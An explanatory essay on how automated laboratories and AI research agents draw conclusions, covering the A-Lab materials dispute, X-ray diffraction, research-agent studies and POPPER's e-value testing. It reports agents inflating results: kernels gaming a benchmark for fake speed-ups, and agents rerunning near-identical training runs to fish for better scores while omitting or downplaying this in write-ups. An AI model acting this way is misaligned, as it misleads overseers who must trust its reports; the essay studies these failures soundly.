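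A kernel's measured speed-up can differ between studies for reasons other than cheating. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with Sakana's and notes that the two projects used different versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's software and timed their kernels differently. Any of these can change the result. The study took Sakana's fastest kernel for each problem and had it reviewed for gaming, but didn't run it again. If the review rejected a kernel, the next fastest took its place.

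Repeating the test also doesn't help if both runs share the same flaw. Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernels, and found programs that passed its correctness check with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Re-running those programs on KernelBench could have given the same false result. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) introduces a stricter test program to replace that check. A second test is most useful when someone else writes it from the specification, as anyone can do for the 593 spheres.

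## Automated laboratories and research agents: experiments and the conclusions drawn from them

A measurement comes from outside the model, but the model or a person still has to decide what it means. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. But Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the published measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new.

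### The A-Lab's loop

The A-Lab runs on several specialised programs instead of one general language model, but it acts, sees the result and decides what to try next, as an agent does. Its targets were inorganic compounds, mostly oxides and phosphates, that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. They came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated compounds, which listed them as theoretical because the standard catalogue of known crystals had no entry for them. For each target, the laboratory works as follows:

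1. A model trained on published recipes looks for known materials similar to the target and proposes up to five sets of starting powders. Another model proposes a temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. An X-ray diffractometer scans the product for eight minutes.
4. Software works out from the scan which compounds the product contains, and in what proportions.
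5. If the target makes up more than half of the product by weight, the A-Lab counts a success. Otherwise it plans a new recipe.

Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, so its ability to try again mattered. Its first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, formed intermediate compounds that would release little energy in reacting to form the target. The A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that would release almost ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70%.

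These revisions depend on step 4. The A-Lab keeps a record of the reactions it has observed and uses that record to skip experiments whose outcome it can infer. If the software misread a product, the mistake could also affect later recipes.

### How a diffraction pattern identifies a compound

The atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, which contains many sets of parallel, evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from neighbouring layers travel different distances, so at most angles the waves cancel. They reinforce each other when the angle $\theta$ between the ray and the layers satisfies Bragg's law,

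$$n\lambda=2d\sin\theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers and $n$ is a whole number. The detector records a peak at each such angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

Software identifies a compound by comparing the measured pattern with patterns calculated for candidate compounds. The standard method, Rietveld refinement, adjusts a model of the sample, including the distances between atoms and the amount of each compound, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

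The A-Lab used a neural network to propose which compounds a sample contained, then ran an automated refinement to confirm them. To estimate confidence, the software made 100 versions of the network by switching off half of its connections at random, and counted how many identified the same compound. But all 100 were trained on the same simulated X-ray diffraction patterns, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in the assumptions behind those patterns.

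One such assumption was that the atoms are ordered, meaning that each kind has its own sites in the crystal. Two kinds of metal atom can often occupy the same sites, and in a disordered form they are mixed over those sites at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered forms, because the calculations can't represent a site that is three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel. Real products are often disordered, and chemists may have known the disordered form for decades.

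Sometimes the pattern can distinguish the two. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, layers that contain both nickel and magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. The arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual copper X-rays, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives

$$\sin\theta=\frac{1.54}{2\times4.20}\approx0.183,$$

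so $\theta$ is about 10.6°. Diffractometers report twice this angle, 21.1°. At that angle, waves from each layer are exactly out of step with waves from the next. If all the layers are alike, as they are on average in the disordered form, the waves cancel and there is no peak. If every second layer contains the nickel, they don't fully cancel, and a peak remains.

The A-Lab's pattern had no peak there. The repeating unit also shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, and its measured size corresponded to about one quarter nickel, as in the recipe. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the product was a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, of a kind chemists have studied for many years. In this case the experiment was sound, but its results were misinterpreted.

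For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the X-ray pattern couldn't show whether the product was the predicted compound, in which tin and antimony are ordered, or a disordered one known since the 1980s. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordering them hardly changes the pattern, and a perfect match with one compound is also a match with the other.

### Four kinds of error

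Szymanski and colleagues classed 36 products as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36, and more than one in many of them.

| Error | Products affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 | KMn₃O₆, where the fit missed some of the main peaks |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, fitted with a disordered structure |
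| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a known disordered form exists | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The catalogue of known crystals already contained the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

The only product without any of these errors was CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose recipe the A-Lab had improved.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. The lower quality matters most where they propose a particular mixture of known compounds in place of the target. It matters much less for Mg₃NiO₄, where a whole peak is missing, or for the tin compound, where even perfect data couldn't have separated the two forms.

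They trace the errors to a "positive testing strategy", which means looking only for evidence that the target is present. If a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z to make the compound XYZ, the product may instead be a mixture of XY and YZ, some other known compound or leftover ingredients. The chemist should test for each of these before concluding that the product is new. The assistants that wrote down their suspicions before probing a user's apps followed a similar rule.

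The second error in the table is more serious than it looks. When the predicted structure didn't fit, Szymanski and colleagues sometimes refined the data with a disordered version and still counted the attempt as a success. That may be a sensible way to find out what is in the sample, but it changes the specification after the result is known.

### The A-Lab team's correction

In January 2026, Nature published a correction to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, whose title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they intended "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes.

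The team then refined all the patterns again by hand, and this time checked whether known compounds could explain the peaks. It confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive, because X-rays alone couldn't distinguish the target from known compounds. Reviewers examined this work after publication. (These 36 are not the same list as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included two products that people had helped to make.)

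The corrected article counts a product as a success if it is either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Mg₃NiO₄ still meets that standard, although the A-Lab made it only after people had reground and reheated the sample. The two groups are therefore partly answering different questions. The correction drops the novelty claim that Leeman and colleagues attacked, but its new analysis is reasonable evidence that the laboratory usually made roughly what it set out to make. People did that analysis two years later, and it played no part in the A-Lab's decisions.

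### Confirming products since the A-Lab

*Dara* (2025) describes newer software from the same Berkeley group that refines several explanations of an X-ray pattern instead of settling on one. The study compares it with a commercial program, Jade, and with human analysts, on mixtures of starting powders and on the products of reactions between pairs of compounds. The software addresses the failure to consider rival explanations, but it can't add information to the pattern, so ordered and disordered arrangements of tin and antimony would still fit it equally well.

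To break such a tie, a laboratory needs another kind of measurement. Szymanski and colleagues recommend electron microscopy and mass spectrometry for the next generation of autonomous laboratories. Chemists also usually measure which elements a new material contains, but most methods for doing this average over the sample. The average provides little information about the target if up to half of the powder is something else. Leeman and colleagues therefore object to the A-Lab's 50% threshold, since solid-state chemists normally aim for an almost pure sample before they describe a new compound.

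The same mistake can occur before any laboratory work, when a program predicts which materials to make. Microsoft presented a tantalum–chromium compound as new and as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its AI model for designing materials. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports that MatterGen had predicted a compound that was already in its training data, and that such tools still often misidentify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

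General-purpose agents are also getting access to instruments. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Zhu and Cai conclude from their review that there is evidence self-driving laboratories can work within limits, but not that they are reliable without supervision. Published experiments seldom test repeated unattended operation, rare hazards or switching to different instruments.

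### Two research papers that experts rejected

Agents that do AI research have simpler instruments, because most of their experiments are program runs, but much more freedom in what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked original authors to review what it wrote. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full web access.

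The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one software fault. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent tested six statistics it had designed from the model's internal workings. None did well, and it concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The programs ran correctly, but the failure of six statistics is weak evidence that other statistics based on the internals would also fail.

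Small experiments make such a leap more likely. Suppose a method beats its rival on 60% of all datasets. It will win on fewer than half the datasets about 32% of the time in a test on five, and about 2% of the time in a test on 101. An agent that drops every method that loses its first small test will therefore often drop a good one. In both projects, the agent began with its most ambitious idea, dropped it after a test on little data, and so ended up with its weakest idea.

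The other question was how well people can control the personas, or characters, that a language model can take on. Here the main failure was the choice of experiments. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied and that one measure might be circular. In a later experiment, however, the agent compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, found that its main claim was wrong and withdrew it.

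The agent also had its own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the experts found. For example, it noted that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general conclusion. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of running better experiments, even though it had more than half of its model budget left. Terminal agents also left detected errors unrepaired, about half of them, but those repairs often took a few lines of code, while the research agent would have had to start again.

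Kirgis and colleagues point out that the subagent's record doesn't prove it is a good judge. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

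### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI found misleading reports by agents in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of giving a language model further training. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen it before. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

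Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. It also slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents had made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Training involves chance, so runs of the same method get different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, even if the method is useless. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

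This comes close to the deliberate tampering in the last section, although the training runs were real. Owen and Bye leave open how much of it was cheating and how much was confusion. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length in their write-ups without making clear that these did little or already existed. The agents therefore failed first in choosing a method, since neither had a good new idea, and then in interpreting the results, since both treated luck as progress. A person would have to check all of the work before using it, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

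Implementing a known idea was also difficult. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it and got the highest score of any agent, but didn't say where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several negative results. Since the method had worked for its inventors, those results were probably due to a faulty implementation or bad settings, but the agent took them as evidence against the idea.

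The AI company Prime Intellect compared autonomous research runs and found that models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

### POPPER: tests that could count against a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Their system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper. One agent identifies something measurable that should be true if a hypothesis is right, and designs a test that could fail to find it. Another agent runs the test on data. The system then decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another test.

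It uses e-values to track the evidence against a null hypothesis, here that the proposed hypothesis is false. An e-value is a number, zero or higher, that must average at most 1 if the null is true. It works like the money held after a series of fair bets against the null. Someone who starts with $1 and reinvests everything in each new bet can't expect to make money if the null is true, so a large final sum is evidence that the null is false.

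Because of this, e-values from successive tests multiply. If three tests give 2, 1.5 and 4, the total after each test is

$$2,\qquad 2\times1.5=3,\qquad 2\times1.5\times4=12.$$

If the null is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. A system that accepts a hypothesis when the total reaches 10 therefore accepts at most 10% of false hypotheses, and in this example it would accept after the third test. It can check the total after every test and stop at any point. With ordinary significance tests, stopping at the first significant result would raise the error rate.

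Most statistical tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null is true. POPPER converts it with the formula

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

The three e-values in the example correspond to p-values of about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.016. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but together they are enough. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, so a result that weak lowers the total.

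The guarantee assumes that each p-value is valid, that each e-value averages at most 1 under the null whatever the earlier tests showed, and that the agent counts every test. Suppose a useless method has an even chance of giving an e-value of 2 or 0. The product of its e-values can reach 10 only if the first four are all 2, which happens about 6% of the time. If the agent discards each unfavorable result and reruns the test, as Sol and Fable 5 did with their training runs, the product will always reach 10 eventually.

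Another assumption is that each test is relevant, meaning that if the main hypothesis is false, the effect the test looks for must also be absent. Suppose the hypothesis is that a gene controls the production of an immune protein, and the test looks for a correlation between the two. They may be correlated only because both are active in immune cells, so the e-value could be very large even though the hypothesis is false. POPPER has a language model judge whether a test is relevant, so the method still relies partly on self-assessment.

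Huang, Jin and colleagues report error rates of roughly 10% or less with the limit set at 10%. They made the false hypotheses for this test by shuffling the data, which removes real correlations of every kind. This checks the statistics and the code well but the relevance judgments poorly, because an irrelevant test also finds nothing in shuffled data. They also report that POPPER did about as well as human scientists on complex biological hypotheses, in about a tenth of the time.

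As with any imperfect check, how far to trust an accepted hypothesis also depends on what share of the proposed hypotheses are true. If 5% are true, and the system accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, about a quarter of the accepted hypotheses are true.

E-values can also compare two specific explanations. Dividing the probability of a measurement if the target compound is present by its probability if only a known rival is present gives an e-value against the rival. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak at 21.1° would have made this e-value very small. For the tin compound, both explanations predict nearly the same pattern, so it would be close to 1, and repeating the same scan would hardly change the combined e-value.
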